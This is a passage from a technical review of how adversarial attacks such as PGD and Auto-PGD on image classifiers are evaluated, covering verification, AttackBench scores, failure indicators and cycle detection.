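The bottom-up search mattered most on network B, where the attack found adversarial examples for 32 pictures with it and 10 without it. Zhang and colleagues report that restarting PGD from the near misses did not help. So on some pictures, PGD had apparently stopped at a point that shared most of its unit states with an adversarial example but still could not reach it. This is very direct evidence of poor local optima, though it comes from a few dozen pictures.

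Running more attacks of the usual kind turned up few additional adversarial examples. On the 2,537 unsettled CIFAR-10 images, six further attacks, including stronger settings of AutoAttack, found one in total. On MNIST, Square Attack found the most, with seven.

### How far verification reaches

Networks A to G have roughly 50,000 to 215,000 weights. Network H has over four million, yet the verifier and the attacks together settled all but one of its pictures. Its developers had trained it to be easy to verify, which lowered its accuracy on clean pictures to only 27%. A WideResNet-28-10, a common size for robustness tests on CIFAR-10, has about 36 million weights. Zhang and colleagues say their attack is not meant for large vision models.

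The obstacle is the number of units that can be either on or off within the budget. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that with many such units, each split simplifies the problem less, and that loose bounds make this worse. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that branch and bound works for any network whose outputs one can bound, not just ReLU networks.

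Verifiers have improved since. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports that its bounds prove more pictures safe without any splitting than strong verifiers do with it. On the attacker's side of the gap, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, replace the switch with the exact condition $b(b - a) = 0$ and search for the smallest lead under it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they reached markedly smaller leads than PGD, which shows that PGD often stops short of the best point. A smaller lead can still be positive, so these results don't measure how many adversarial examples PGD missed.

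*FocusBranch* (2026) used a different kind of budget, which limits how many pixels may change. It verified 2,799 of 3,189 candidate cases and left 12.2% unresolved. With a budget of three pixels, it verified 99.8%. These figures don't cover small changes to every pixel, the budget that PGD usually works with.

### AttackBench: distance from the best known attack

On larger networks, a tester can only compare attacks with each other. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image.

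Their measure uses the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. Let $A$ be the area under an attack's curve, $A^*$ the area when the tester keeps the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found for each picture, $\rho$ the clean accuracy, and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which this combined attack breaks everything. Then

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

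An attack that never succeeds scores 0, and one that always matches the best known result scores 1. If $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 9, $A^*$ is 3 and $A$ is 3.3, the score is $5.7/6 = 95\%$.

In the maximum norm, averaged over five CIFAR-10 networks, targeted Auto-PGD came first with 97.6% and untargeted Auto-PGD second with 97.5%. The basic iterative method, an older form of PGD, was third with 94.6%, and PGD was fourth. On four ImageNet networks, targeted Auto-PGD came first with 99.2% and untargeted Auto-PGD fifth with 97.0%. None of the attacks that came first under any norm used a fixed step size.

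An attack's implementation can affect its results more than the algorithm does. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97.0% in one library and 39.1% in its developers' version. Cinà and colleagues note that the library uses the DLR loss by default, while the original uses the cross-entropy loss.

The "optimum" here is only the best result among the attacks tested, so a picture on which they all fail looks safe. The 88 pictures that BaB-Attack broke were of this kind. The score also averages over budgets, so an attack can do well overall and still fall short at 8/255.

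### Signs of failure inside a single run

Other tests look at how an attack behaved. Pintor and colleagues defined six indicators, each with a suggested remedy.

| Indicator | Fires when | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the gradient is zero or its computation fails | replace the faulty part's derivative |
| 2 | the loss varies by 10% or more among very close points | average over such points |
| 3 | the final picture fails although an earlier one succeeded | return the best picture |
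| 4 | the last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total progress | more or larger steps |
| 5 | the picture fools a surrogate but not the target | include the whole defence in the attack |
| 6 | the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | change the objective |

At least one indicator fired on the original evaluation of each of seven defences. After the remedies, the defences' accuracy on 100 pictures, originally between 32% and 95%, fell to at most 9%. No indicator fired on an undefended network or on an adversarially trained one that kept 48% accuracy.

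The sixth indicator, which fires when an unlimited attack fails, is meant to detect poor local optima, but it is hard to interpret. It fired for Auto-PGD on all six of the more recent robust networks that Pintor and colleagues examined, on between two and ten of the ten pictures they sampled. They conclude that those evaluations are unreliable. But an unlimited attack can get stuck far outside the budget, and that failure has no bearing on robustness at 8/255. The indicator can also miss the problem. On Feature Scattering, an unlimited attack broke every picture, so the indicator would not have fired, yet PGD within the budget missed about 3,200 pictures that AutoAttack broke. Pintor and colleagues warn that the absence of a warning does not prove that a defence is robust.

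### Stopping when PGD cycles

A cycle is a more exact signal, because once fixed-step PGD starts repeating, more steps from the same starting point cannot help. Doldo and colleagues store a short numerical fingerprint of every perturbation and stop the run when one recurs. This gives the same accuracy as the full run.

With a limit of 1,000 steps, stopping PGD once it cycled saved 42% to 92% of the steps on five ImageNet networks and 46% to 96% on three CIFAR-10 networks. On CIFAR-100 it saved over 95% on two networks but under 2% on two others, where most of the pictures that survived the attack had not cycled within the limit. For those pictures, a tester cannot rule out that PGD would have found an adversarial example with more steps.

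Restarting from a random point after each cycle lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points within 500 steps. So most restarts failed too, either because the images had no adversarial examples to find or because random starts kept leading to similar local optima.

Doldo and colleagues also report that fixed-step PGD often does as well as Auto-PGD or better. They ran both attacks for 500 steps with the cross-entropy loss on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, and PGD left lower accuracy on five. Three of the differences are small, between 0.2 and 1.2 points, and Auto-PGD was ahead in two of those. The other four are between 7 and 11 points in PGD's favour, which is suspicious. On one of these networks Auto-PGD left 69.35% accuracy, whereas Pintor and colleagues measured 59% with the same attack and loss, although on only 100 pictures. The ImageNet result in *AttackBench* suggests that the original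 Auto-PGD code can fail badly on some networks with the cross-entropy loss. Until somebody explains the four large gaps, it is safer to assume that the two attacks perform similarly when both work properly, and a tester should run both.

### Loss curves and gradient alignment

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a small single-author study, Durgule (2026) examined whether the path of an attack reveals how robust a network is. The study recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly labelled pictures for each of three models. All three used the same small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures. One was trained normally, and the other two were adversarially trained with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

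The two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but at a budget of 0.2 one kept 8.35% accuracy and the other 68.24%. Durgule concludes that smooth curves do not measure robustness.

The comparison is weak evidence because the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the models kept 72.98% and 75.26% accuracy, so similar curves are expected. Gradient alignment, the cosine between gradients at successive steps, averaged 0.758 for one model and 0.198 for the other at the first step, although the abstract describes it as similar. The measure that best separated the models was the step at which the label first changed, which is close to measuring robust accuracy itself. The conclusion may well be right, but the Feature Scattering results support it better, because PGD's progress against that defence levelled off while thousands of images were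 still breakable.

### Tests of guided attacks

None of these tests included an attack guided by a trained auxiliary model. *AttackBench* has no surrogate-guided attacks, LAFEAT or learned optimisers, and it also omits GAMA. The closest attack tested was PGD with diversified starts, which takes its directions from the target model itself. Even with 500 restarts, it was one of the three attacks that failed on all 88 images that BaB-Attack later broke.

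Those 88 pictures would make a good first test. Each has an adversarial example that PGD missed, so any picture on which a guided attack succeeded would be a clear case of guidance helping. But none of the eight networks is a label-smoothed defence, the kind on which guidance has helped most. To test that kind, a tester could train a label-smoothed network of the same size and verify it.

Cycle detection would also work on the match-and-deceive attack if the attack uses a fixed step and no momentum. The tester could run PGD until it cycles, then switch to the guided objective and count how many pictures change label. Switching instead to the DLR loss, which uses no surrogate, would show how much of the effect depends on the surrogate. *AttackBench* counts only passes through the target model, not those through the surrogate, so it would give a guided attack an unfair advantage.
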